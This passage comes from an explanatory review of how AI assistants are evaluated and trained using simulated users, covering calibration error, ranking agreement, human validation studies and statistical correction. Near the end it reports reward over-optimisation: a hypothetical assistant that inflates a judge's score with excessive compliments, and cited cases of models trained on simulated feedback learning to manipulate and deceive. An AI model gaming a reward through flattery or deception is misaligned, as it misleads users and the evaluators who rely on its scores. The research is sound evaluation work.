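| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made GPT-5-mini less polite and slower to reveal information, as intended. But it also made the model twice as uncertain as people and, despite the instruction to show frustration, less emotional. The model's success rates also moved further from people's. This was one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work. Still, a developer who fixes the obvious faults should measure the others again.

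The people in this study may also have been more cooperative than real customers, because the researchers discarded conversations that a GPT-5 check flagged as careless or out of character.

### Measuring errors that cancel out

*Lost in Simulation* asks whether simulated customers make the same tasks easy or hard as people do. It uses a measure called calibration error. The researchers divide the tasks into levels of difficulty, find the gap between success with people and success with simulated users at each level, and average the gaps:

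Calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated users at level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 40% of hard tasks and 60% of easy ones with people, and on 20% and 80% with simulated users. The average is 50% in both cases, so comparing the averages would show no difference, but the calibration error is 20 percentage points.

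To set the difficulty levels, the researchers ran the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant. They picked three tasks that had been completed successfully in none of the five runs, three that had been completed in one, and so on up to five. Eight groups had about 40 people each and a ninth had 22. Each person did four of the 18 tasks.

The assistant completed 45.2% of tasks with participants in the United States and 50% with simulated customers, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The largest gap was on the hardest tasks, where simulated customers never succeeded but people succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time, people succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

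Part of the first gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task that succeeds 30% of the time will fail five runs in a row about 17% of the time, so the bottom level probably includes some tasks that simulated customers would complete if they tried again. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second gap. The average shop task succeeded about 68% of the time in simulation, so new runs of tasks at the 60% level would be more likely to do slightly better than much worse. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of either gap.

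Part of the calibration error of 15.1 is also due to chance. Even a perfect simulator wouldn't score zero, because the formula ignores the direction of chance differences, so they always add to the error. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the error between groups of people was 8.1 points, which shows how much error to expect when nothing is wrong with the simulator. GPT-4o's error was 9.6. These figures aren't directly comparable with 15.1, because the study used more tasks, a stronger assistant and difficulty levels averaged over many simulators.

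### Whose behaviour the simulated customer matches

*Lost in Simulation* also compares groups of users. Its American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
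|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though the second figure comes from only 22 people. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the assistant more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the right item for the wrong version. Because the groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that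 the wording of the messages caused these differences.

For Indian participants, the simulation is a problem, but the assistant may not be. Their success rate wasn't significantly different from that of the other young participants, but simulated customers predicted it as badly as they did for young speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tests only with the standard simulated customer will get results that best fit speakers of Standard American English, and won't see that the assistant serves some other users worse.

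Giving the simulated customer a nationality didn't reliably reduce the calibration error. When the researchers gave it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. The equivalent change for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points, and for Nigeria it made almost no difference. Telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the error for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but increased it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. With so few tasks, some of these changes may be due to chance.

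The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers to see who was at fault. The assistant alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. Human customers misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them more often than simulated customers did. Some of these errors would also happen in an actual shop, where people forget things and give the wrong order number. But real customers can't misread instructions about what they want, so the success rates with people may be lower in the study than they would be in a shop.

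### Ranking assistants

The three studies appear to conflict mostly because they compared different things. *SimulatorArena* had people talk to nine assistants, so it can test whether simulated users rank assistants the way people do. The two τ-bench studies each had people talk to only one assistant, so they can show that a simulated success rate is wrong, but not whether simulation would rank two assistants in the wrong order.

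Simulated scores will rank assistants correctly if simulation inflates every score equally, but it may not. Suppose assistant A asks for missing details, while assistant B assumes that customers will provide them. With simulated customers, who do provide them, A might complete 70% of tasks and B 75%. With people, A might complete 65% and B 55%.

The table shows seven of the assistants in *SimulatorArena*. People rated them in the original conversations, and the best simulators scored them in a later test of 18 assistants with similar but not identical tasks. (GPT-4o is a slightly newer version in the later test.)

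| Assistant | Tutoring, people | Tutoring, simulated | Writing, people | Writing, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.41 | 8.84 | 8.45 | 9.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | 8.47 | 9.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 8.53 | 9.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 8.63 | 8.98 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.49 | 8.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 8.67 | 8.82 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 5.92 | 5.57 |

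For tutoring, people and simulated users ranked these seven in the same order. For writing, they agreed that Phi-3 medium was by far the worst but ranked the other six in nearly opposite orders. This disagreement is weak evidence against the simulator, because people's averages for those six differed by only 0.22 points, with 51 conversations each. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, each average is uncertain by about 0.4 points, so the human ranking may be no more reliable than the simulated one.

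In the full test, 17 of the 18 assistants got simulated writing scores between 8.82 and 9.10. GPT-5 scored only 0.26 points higher than the small Llama 3.1 8B. Scores like these can identify a bad writing assistant, but they are weak evidence of which of two good ones people would prefer.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested rankings with newer simulators and harder work. They used 351 real sessions in which people and AI agents made things such as web apps, games and design assets. Each simulator played these users with nine agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each reaction, and the researchers calculated satisfaction as:

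(acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / all labelled reactions and stops

If an agent gets four acceptances, one stop, two corrections, one rejection and two requests to add something, its score is (4 + 1 − 2 − 1) / 10, or 0.2. The same formula, applied to about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent, gave the ranking that the simulated scores were meant to match.

*SimulatorArena*'s method, running on the small GPT-5-mini, matched the real ranking best. Its agreement was 0.67 on Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With nine agents, that means ordering about 30 of the 36 pairs correctly. A simulator using Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced users' behaviour, goals and requirements better overall, but its agreement was only 0.44, or about 26 pairs. The four-pair difference could easily be chance, but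 it gives no reason to assume that the most realistic simulator will rank agents best.

The human scores in this comparison are weaker evidence than those in *SimulatorArena*, because users gave no ratings and a model inferred their satisfaction from what they wrote. The formula also counts every stop as a sign of satisfaction, although some users stop because they have given up.

Simulated users can also miss important differences. In one test, a user had asked for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files, and another delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

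The usual checks on simulators can easily miss such failures. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways and applied three existing sets of checks, including *SimulatorArena*'s. Each set detected only five or six of the faults. None detected a simulated user that was told to excuse one agent's errors, although this instruction changed the agents' scores and ranks. The researchers' own checks detected all ten faults, but the researchers had also designed the faults.

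### Estimating success and satisfaction

The table of tutors also shows why simulated averages are poor estimates of people's averages. Simulated users rated GPT-4o mini a full point higher than people did, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about half a point higher, and Llama 3.1 8B slightly lower, so subtracting the same amount from every simulated average wouldn't correct the errors.

Estimates also change with the model that plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same GPT-4o assistant completed 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven newer simulators with GPT-5.5 as the assistant on 375 tasks from later versions of τ-bench. Average success still ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator, and from 58.8% to 88.6% in the shop tasks. A success rate published without the simulator's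 name therefore omits a choice that can change the result by up to 30 points.

Jain and Sandhu also cast doubt on one explanation for the high success rates. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that simulated customers make the assistant's job easier partly by volunteering information. In *UserProxyBench*, volunteering information was the most common way simulated customers broke their instructions, but the assistant's success rate was on average 4.3 points lower when they did so. GPT-5.5 may be good enough to get the information anyway, or patience with errors may help an assistant more than early information does.

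Early disclosure still changes what the test measures. In successful conversations where the simulated customer volunteered information, the assistant got the same score with about one fewer tool call on average. Overall, the simulated customer broke at least one of its instructions in 24.4% of successful conversations. This figure measures how often it disobeyed the test's rules, not how closely it resembled people, who also break such rules.

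A simulator's messages can be unrealistic even if its judgements are good. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a simulated user of a search assistant agreed well with human assessors about which results were relevant. But the simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never found the passages that real users' queries did. Asking it to be terse and showing it real messages changed the word counts, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones. If an assistant struggles to understand short, vague requests, scores from such a simulator will probably be too high, however well the simulator judges answers.

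An absolute figure such as "82% of users were satisfied" therefore needs support from real people's ratings of at least a sample of conversations.

### Predicting one person's reaction

A simulator that imitates a particular person still predicts that person's rating badly. In *SimulatorArena*, the correlation between simulated and human ratings of single conversations was 0.36 for tutoring and 0.33 for writing, even with the profiles that worked best for groups.

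Some of this error is unavoidable because people rate the same assistant so differently. When two workers wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed in 78.5% of 186 pairs and were more than a point apart in 41.9%. For tutoring, 85.3% of 34 such pairs disagreed. In about a third of these, one worker reached the right answer and the other didn't, so they had reason to feel differently. A simulator that gave both workers the assistant's average rating would be wrong about at least one of them most of the time.

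Even the modest correlations may overstate how well the simulated workers would predict new reactions, because the profiles came from the conversations the workers had just rated. One trait was how the worker expressed emotions such as frustration. If a bad tutor frustrated someone, the profile might describe that person as easily frustrated. The simulated worker would then be frustrated with the same tutor, and the low rating would look like a successful prediction. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested a similar fault by turning dissatisfaction with one agent into a permanent trait. The simulated user then stayed critical of agents that did what it asked, which made the ranking of agents less accurate.

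The same difficulty affects a newer method from *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026), which compresses a person's conversation into a set of numbers and turns these into instructions for a simulated user. Kantharuban and Mueller tested it on 483 of the human conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had collected. It was better than other profile-based methods at reproducing which people succeeded at which tasks. But the numbers were derived from finished conversations, and they acknowledge that some information about the outcome may remain in them. Like Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, they found that the simulators that best resembled people were often not the ones that best reproduced people's results.

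Training may bring simulators' ratings closer to people's. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) had simulators rate the assistant after every turn of the *SimulatorArena* conversations and averaged the ratings. At every model size, trained simulators agreed with the workers better than prompted ones did. However, they were rating the workers' real conversations, which is easier than predicting both how a conversation will go and how the person will feel about it.

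A fair test of how well a person's ratings can be predicted has to leave the conversation being rated out of that person's profile. PersTurnBench, described earlier, does this, and its judge's scores for single replies correlated at only 0.36 with the users' own ratings.

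## Checking a simulator with a small human study

The human studies in the last section involved hundreds of conversations, which is more than most developers can collect each time they change an assistant. A smaller study, with perhaps 100 human conversations per assistant, can still show how far to trust simulated scores and correct some of their errors. It has five steps:

1. Write down the claim that the simulated scores have to support, and how large an error would matter.
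2. Choose both easy and hard tasks, and people from the groups that will use the assistant.
3. Have these people talk to the assistants themselves and rate them.
4. Measure how much people's results differ from one another's.
5. Compare the simulated users with people whose conversations played no part in building or tuning them.

### Stating the claim

A claim based on simulated ratings may be a ranking (people prefer A to B), a level (people would give A 8.6 out of 10) or a difference (people would rate A 0.3 points above B). Checking a level requires human ratings of only one assistant, while checking a ranking or a difference requires ratings of both. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that making simulated people resemble real ones is useful for exploring ideas, but that firm conclusions need human data and a statistical correction.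 By that standard, a developer can use simulated users to look for replies that might annoy people, but needs human data and the correction to choose which assistant to release.

For a level or a difference, the developer also needs a margin, which is the largest error that wouldn't change the decision. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compares this margin with the 95% interval for the gap between simulated and human results. If the margin is 0.5 points, an interval of 0.1 to 0.4 supports the simulated result, 0.6 to 1.2 contradicts it, and 0.1 to 0.7 leaves the question open. The developer should set the margin in advance, because a margin based on the interval's width would make a small, imprecise study easier to pass.

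Many results are inconclusive even with large samples. Zerhoudi had six language models answer 60 opinion questions as residents of 12 countries, then compared their answers with existing surveys. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the surveys supported 20% of the 14,388 simulated differences between countries, contradicted 32% and were inconclusive on 48%.

The difference between two estimates can be more accurate than the estimates themselves, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. In Zerhoudi's study, the six models shared 58% of the error variance, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. But the average error fell only from 19.9 percentage points for the estimates themselves to 16.6 for the differences. Zerhoudi notes that errors would cancel between two assistants only if the simulator's bias were similar for both, which a developer has to test.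 In *SimulatorArena*, the bias was not similar across the tutors.

### Choosing tasks and people

*Lost in Simulation* found that simulation erred in opposite directions on the hardest tasks and on moderately difficult ones, so a study that used only one kind could suggest a correction in the wrong direction. If hard tasks make up a larger share of the study than of real use, the developer has to weight the results by each kind's share of real use. Suppose simulated scores are 0.5 points too high on hard tasks and 1.5 points too high on easy ones. If hard tasks are half the study but only a fifth of real use, the right correction is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.3 points, not the study's average of 1.0.

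A small study can't measure average ratings precisely for many groups of users. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average from 100 people is uncertain by about 0.4 points, and an average from 20 by about 0.9. Recruiting enough people from the one or two groups that matter most is therefore better than recruiting a handful from each of ten.

A developer with several simulators can focus human checking on the cases where they disagree. Zerhoudi tested this by setting aside the 20% of differences on which the models disagreed most, as if people would check them. Among differences with a clear verdict, this lowered the share that were wrong from 63.7% to 54.8%. Disagreement therefore helps in choosing what people should check first, but the models may share an error, so their agreement is poor evidence that a result is right.

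### Conversations instead of transcripts

Having people read simulated conversations costs less than having them talk to the assistants, but it tests something different. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference. In the study, 897 paid participants held 4,146 conversations, totalling 14,736 turns, with a Google shopping assistant. They looked for items such as shoes or coats as if shopping for themselves, and could stop whenever they liked. Afterwards they reviewed the conversation and recorded, for each turn, how likely they were to buy something and what they had felt, such as satisfaction, confusion or frustration.

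A language model then estimated the shoppers' satisfaction from the transcripts, and so did outside human raters. On Kendall's τ, the model's estimates agreed with the shoppers' own reports at only 0.165 and the outside raters' at 0.155. But the model and the outside raters agreed with each other at 0.579. A developer who compared the judge only with people reading transcripts would think it worked fairly well, though neither could tell much about how the shoppers had felt. (The shoppers ticked boxes and the model used a five-point scale, which may have weakened the match somewhat.)

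Kirk and colleagues used a design that separates errors in judging from errors in conversing. They ran two simulated versions of their human experiment. In one, GPT-4o read a person's four conversations and ranked the assistants. In the other, it received the same instructions as the person, held its own four conversations, and then ranked the assistants. If the first ranking matches the person's and the second doesn't, the problem is probably in how the simulated user talks rather than how it judges.

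People's results also vary, so a simulator can't be expected to match them perfectly. Meshi and colleagues measured this variation by comparing two separate random sets of 300 human conversations. The two sets scored 92.7 against each other on the User-Sim Index described earlier, so 92.7 is a fairer target for a simulator than 100.

### Testing with a deliberately bad assistant

The shoppers in ConvApparel didn't know there were two assistants. A helpful one handled about four in five tasks. For the other, the researchers had made the product search worse and written instructions to misread requests subtly, ask irrelevant questions and add trivia. Shoppers reported being satisfied 38% of the time with the good assistant and 23% with the bad one. They reported being frustrated 6% of the time with the good assistant and 16% with the bad one. They may have been more forgiving than ordinary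 customers, because the researchers had told them to expect an experimental prototype that might perform poorly, according to a summary for Google that is also called *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026).

Meshi and colleagues used these conversations to test three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, with instructions to keep its messages short and become more negative if it made no progress, and permission to leave at any time. The second also received, at each turn, the three human conversations most similar to its own. The third was Gemini 2.5 Flash fine-tuned on the human conversations. Each simulator held 300 conversations with each assistant.

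**Population statistics.** The researchers compared how often simulated users and people did various things. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two groups in the share at or below any given value. If 70% of people and 20% of simulated users finish within three turns, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.5. These are some of the results with the good assistant:

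| Behaviour | Prompt only | With examples | Fine-tuned | People against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Number of words | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Asking questions | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The simulator with examples was closer to people than the prompted one on nine of 11 behaviours, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer on eight. However, both had learned from the same pool of shoppers that the researchers compared them with, so these results probably overstate how close they are to people. Overall, neither was nearly as close to people as people were to one another.

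To measure how human the simulated conversations looked, the researchers trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a conversation was human. It was right 99% of the time, and on average it gave the simulated conversations a 0.4% chance of being human. Every simulator scored so low that the classifier couldn't show which was best. A much simpler program that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time, so much of what distinguishes simulated users from humans is their choice of words, which may have little to do with how they rate an assistant.

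The score also depends on the simulators in the classifier's training data. A classifier trained to recognise only the prompted simulator gave the fine-tuned one a 96% chance of being human. One trained on the fine-tuned simulator still recognised 96% of the prompted simulator's conversations. A new simulator may therefore get a high score just because the classifier wasn't trained on its faults.

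In the most demanding test, the researchers took examples and training data only from conversations with the good assistant, then had the simulators talk to the bad one. Both simulators that had learned from people showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as the shoppers had. According to Meshi and Goldman, the prompted simulator mostly stayed polite and patient, although the researchers had told it in the prompt that a lack of progress would probably worsen its mood.

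The fine-tuned simulator came closest to people in this test. Its statistic for accepting recommendations was 0.02, against 0.10 for the simulator with examples and 0.20 for the prompted one. For the number of turns, the figures were 0.44, 0.65 and 0.87, so even the best simulator was still far from human. (The paper's text puts the fine-tuned simulator ahead with the good assistant and the one with examples ahead here, but its tables show the reverse in both cases.)

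This is good evidence that training on human conversations can help a simulator respond to an assistant it wasn't trained on, but weaker evidence that the simulator can match the reactions of new people. Each participant did four tasks. If the assistant was randomly assigned separately for each task, nearly everyone who used the bad assistant also used the good one, so the simulators may have learned from the same people whose reactions they later had to match. A later paper, *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), used the same procedure to collect a second dataset, ConvApparel-V2, which could provide a cleaner test if its participants were new.

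The test also doesn't show that the simulated users' own ratings would be right, because a language model estimated their satisfaction from the transcripts. For the human shoppers, the model's estimates had exaggerated the difference between the two assistants.

A developer can run a simpler version of the test with a deliberately bad assistant, such as one that forgets the user's budget and repeats its questions. Suppose people rate the usual assistant 7.5 and the bad one 5.0, while simulated users rate them 8.6 and 8.2. The simulated ratings drop by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.5 for people, so smaller faults would probably not show up in the simulated ratings. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a simulator may give a terrible assistant lower scores and still be unable to tell two good ones apart. Meshi and colleagues also point out that they tried only one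 kind of bad assistant, in one kind of shop, and did not try others, such as a long-winded one.

### Checks that use existing conversations

A developer who already has records of real users can start checking a simulator without recruiting anyone. Kruff and colleagues built Sim4IA-Bench from 160 sessions on CORE, a search engine for academic papers. In the test sessions, they withheld the user's last query and asked each simulator for ten guesses at it. They compared the guesses with the real query, both in meaning and in the search results each query returned. Another measure rewarded simulators for ranking good guesses near the top and penalised them if the ten guesses were nearly the same.

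The penalty is needed because people often change a query only slightly, so a simulator can score well by repeating the previous one. In one version of the task, for which teams submitted 30 sets of guesses, a simple rule-based method that stayed close to the user's own queries produced search results most like the real ones. This result doesn't show that the method is a good model of a user who changes direction.

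The conversational half of Sim4IA-Bench is less realistic. The users had typed queries into a search engine, and a language model later wrote the assistant's replies with access to the users' upcoming queries. Most simulated messages still read like search queries. A simulated message that differs from the real one may still be something the user could reasonably have written. Above all, predicting the next message doesn't test satisfaction, so this kind of check can help a developer reject a poor simulator but can't replace human ratings.

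A developer should also test the scoring method by breaking the simulator on purpose and seeing whether its score falls. In the experiment with ten planted faults, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found that the combined scores from earlier sets of checks were higher for simulated users told to approve broken work than for normal ones. Their own measures of group behaviour had a similar weakness. The normal simulated users talked for too long, so making them leave too early brought their conversations closer to real ones and raised the score.

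### Correcting simulated scores with human ones

Once people have rated the assistants, the developer can use their ratings to correct the simulated averages as well as to check them. The method, called prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. It combines many cheap predictions with a few true measurements:

Corrected average = average of all simulated scores − average of (simulated score − human score) on matched tasks

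A matched task here is one that a person and a simulated user have both done with the same assistant. In this invented example, simulated users hold 2,000 conversations with each assistant, and people do 100 matched tasks with each.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all simulated scores | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| How much lower people scored on matched tasks | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Corrected average | 7.0 | 7.4 |

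The simulated users prefer A, but B is ahead once each assistant's score is corrected separately. A shared correction would leave A ahead by 0.3, because subtracting the same number from both scores doesn't change the difference between them. Subtracting the average gap of 1.25 points gives 7.35 for A and 7.05 for B, and subtracting the gap measured only on A gives 7.0 and 6.7.

The correction also shows how uncertain the comparison is. If simulated scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the uncorrected lead for A is 0.3 ± 0.06, which looks conclusive. But the gap between simulated and human scores varies from task to task, and if its standard deviation is 1.9 points, each assistant's corrected average has a standard error of √(1.9²/100 + 1²/2,000), or about 0.19. The lead for B is then 0.4 ± 0.53, so the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.93. After the correction, there is no longer evidence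 that A is better, but there isn't enough to conclude that B is. The developer would need about 370 matched tasks per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.4.

More simulated conversations would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 human ones. It would help more to have each person talk to both assistants, in random order, and correct the difference in scores directly. A generous rater would then raise both scores without changing the difference.

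### How much human effort the correction saves

The human ratings alone would have given an interval almost as narrow. If they have a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 per assistant give a margin of ± 0.55, compared with ± 0.53 after adding thousands of simulated conversations. When the simulated scores are poor predictions, the plain correction can even be less precise than using the human ratings alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulated scores a weight, λ:

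Corrected average = human average + λ × (average of all simulated scores − simulated average on matched tasks)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. The method chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval.

Combining simulated and human scores can reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most the square of the correlation between the two scores for single conversations, even with the best weight and unlimited simulated conversations. In *SimulatorArena*, that correlation was at best about 0.36, which would save 13% of the ratings. Saving half would take a correlation of about 0.71. For now, combining the two probably helps more by removing bias from the simulated scores than by reducing the number of people needed.

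Researchers have mostly used the method to correct model judges. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used it to rank models on exam-style questions, with correct labels for 5% or 10% of the data. With 5% labelled, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.77 on one set of science questions and 0.79 on a set of maths problems, and the intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time.

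*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes a case at Amazon in which a model judge rated three versions of a search system about equally, and all too highly. Combining 8,400 of its judgements with 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, separated the versions. A live test with customers confirmed the order, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is the best evidence so far that a small human sample can correct a biased comparison, but it is one case, and a random ordering of three versions would be right one time in six. It also concerned search results, where the judge and the experts assess the same output. With simulated users, the simulated conversation and the human one may go in different directions, so their scores are likely to match less well.

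The correction works for win rates too. Suppose a judge prefers A in 60% of 2,000 comparisons. In 200 comparisons that people also score, the judge prefers A 62% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The judge's rate is 7 points higher than people's, so the corrected win rate is 60 − 7, or 53%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an alternative that uses the judge's error rates. If a judge passes 90% of good replies, 20% of bad ones and 62% of all replies, the true share of good replies is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 60%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference gives narrower confidence intervals than this method.

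The error-rate method can give badly wrong results when a developer measures a judge's error rates once and reuses them for every assistant, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, the judge Mistral Large was 38 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one when the answers came from Qwen 2.5, but only 9 points more likely when they came from Gemma 3. In the case study, using the same correction for two models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence.

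### What the correction assumes

The method works even if the simulator is biased in any direction, but the matched tasks must be a random sample of the tasks in the full simulation, or the developer must weight them to match. The people must also represent the assistant's users. If they are all students, the method estimates what students would say, even if many of the simulated users are retired.

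The simulated users on matched tasks must also be built the same way as the others. If their profiles come from the human conversations, as in *SimulatorArena*, they will probably resemble people more than the rest do, and the correction will be too small. The developer also can't tune the simulator's prompt on the matched tasks. A prompt adjusted until its scores agree with those of the 100 people will show almost no gap on their tasks but may still show a large gap on others.

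A correction can also improve simulated scores for people outside the sample. Zerhoudi measured the simulator's error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the simulated answers for five others, which reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting the errors from unrelated questions increased the average error. Reusing a correction for a new version of an assistant is riskier, because the new version may have habits that simulated users like and people don't. A developer who does this should at least repeat a few dozen human conversations with the new version.

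### What to disclose

Readers can't judge a simulated score without knowing how the developer produced it. A report should include at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Simulated user | The model and its exact version, the full prompt, the profiles and hidden facts, and any training data |
| Judge | The model and version, the prompt and rubric, and what information it sees |
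| Ending | The stop rule, the turn cap, and whether the user can leave unsatisfied |
| Failures | How many conversations reached the cap, ended early or broke down, and how they count in the score |
| Second simulator | The same results with a different model playing the user |
| Human check | Who took part, how many conversations they held, how far they agreed, and whether any of their data helped to build the simulator |
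| Scores | Results before and after correction for each assistant, with intervals |

The second simulator should come from a different developer, since two versions of one model are likely to share errors. If it reverses the ranking, the report should give both results, because averaging them would hide that the winner depends on the simulator.

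## What happens when assistants are trained to satisfy simulated users

A developer can use a satisfaction score to train an assistant as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, the assistant holds several conversations with a simulated user who makes the same request each time, and a judge gives each conversation a score, which serves as the reward. Suppose five conversations get 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, which average 7.4. The training program makes the replies in the conversation that scored 9 more likely, because it was 1.6 points above the average, and those in the conversation that scored 6 less likely. It repeats this with thousands of requests.

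A score that ranks existing assistants correctly can still be a poor reward for training. Suppose a judge's score is the user's real satisfaction plus half a point for every compliment the assistant gives. If existing assistants differ by at least a point in real satisfaction and give at most one compliment per conversation, the judge ranks them correctly. An assistant with a real satisfaction of 6 and one compliment scores 6.5. During training it learns to give seven compliments, which annoys users and lowers their satisfaction to 5 but raises its score to 8.5. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Checking the judge against human ratings of the old assistants wouldn't have revealed the problem, because none of them gave that many compliments.

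The assistant can exploit faults in the judge, such as a bias toward longer replies, or in the simulated user, such as a tendency to accept anything. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on simulated users' feedback learned to manipulate and deceive.

### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters in training. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, and changed only the simulated user. Two judge models scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for how well it met the user's needs, and the reward was the average of the two scores. The judges saw a summary of what the user wanted, but the assistant did not. Each training run used about 100,000 conversations, which lasted at most five turns.

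The same 14-billion-parameter model simulated the user in four ways. In the simplest, the researchers used only a prompt, asking the model to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. In another, the conversation opened with a real person's message from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A third version added a randomly chosen style, such as impatience or careless typing. In the last, they fine-tuned the model on real users' messages from WildChat, much as UserLM's developers had done, and again opened with a real message.

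The researchers then compared the trained assistants with the untrained one on WildBench, where three judge models checked the replies. In the side-by-side study described earlier, 283 people also used two of the trained assistants to write blog posts, stories or personal statements.

| Simulated user in training | Judges' score with that user, before and after (out of 100) | WildBench win rate over untrained | People's win rate over untrained |
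|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 → 88.5 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, real opening | 63.3 → 86.8 | 59.9% | – |
| Prompted, real opening, varied styles | 63.1 → 83.8 | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 60.9 → 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Each assistant gained 20 to 24 points with the simulated user it was trained with, so the training scores did not show which would do best elsewhere. People had no clear preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the prompted user (the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 46.5% to 54.9%). That interval allows for a small improvement, which did appear on WildBench. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to both, with a win rate of 57.3% over the other trained assistant.

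In the human comparison, the simulated users differed in more than fine-tuning, because only the fine-tuned one began with real messages. On WildBench, real openings alone raised the win rate from 55.4% to 59.9%, about a third of the way to the 68.4% reached with the fine-tuned user, so they may also explain some of people's preference. WildBench may also favour the fine-tuned user, since its questions come from the same source as that user's training data, though from different conversations. The people in the writing study came from elsewhere, which makes their preference more convincing.

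The benefit depended on the task. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user satisfied 10 to 13 percentage points more checklist items in creative writing, role-playing and editing than the one trained with the simplest prompted user, but the two did not differ significantly in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that maths and coding depend mostly on the assistant's ability to solve problems. In the human study, participants often described the writing of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as personal and attentive to context, though some found it too long. They called the other trained assistant thorough but stiff, and said it used too many bullet points. The human study included only writing tasks, so the 58.1% may not apply to other work.

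### Testing with unfamiliar simulated users

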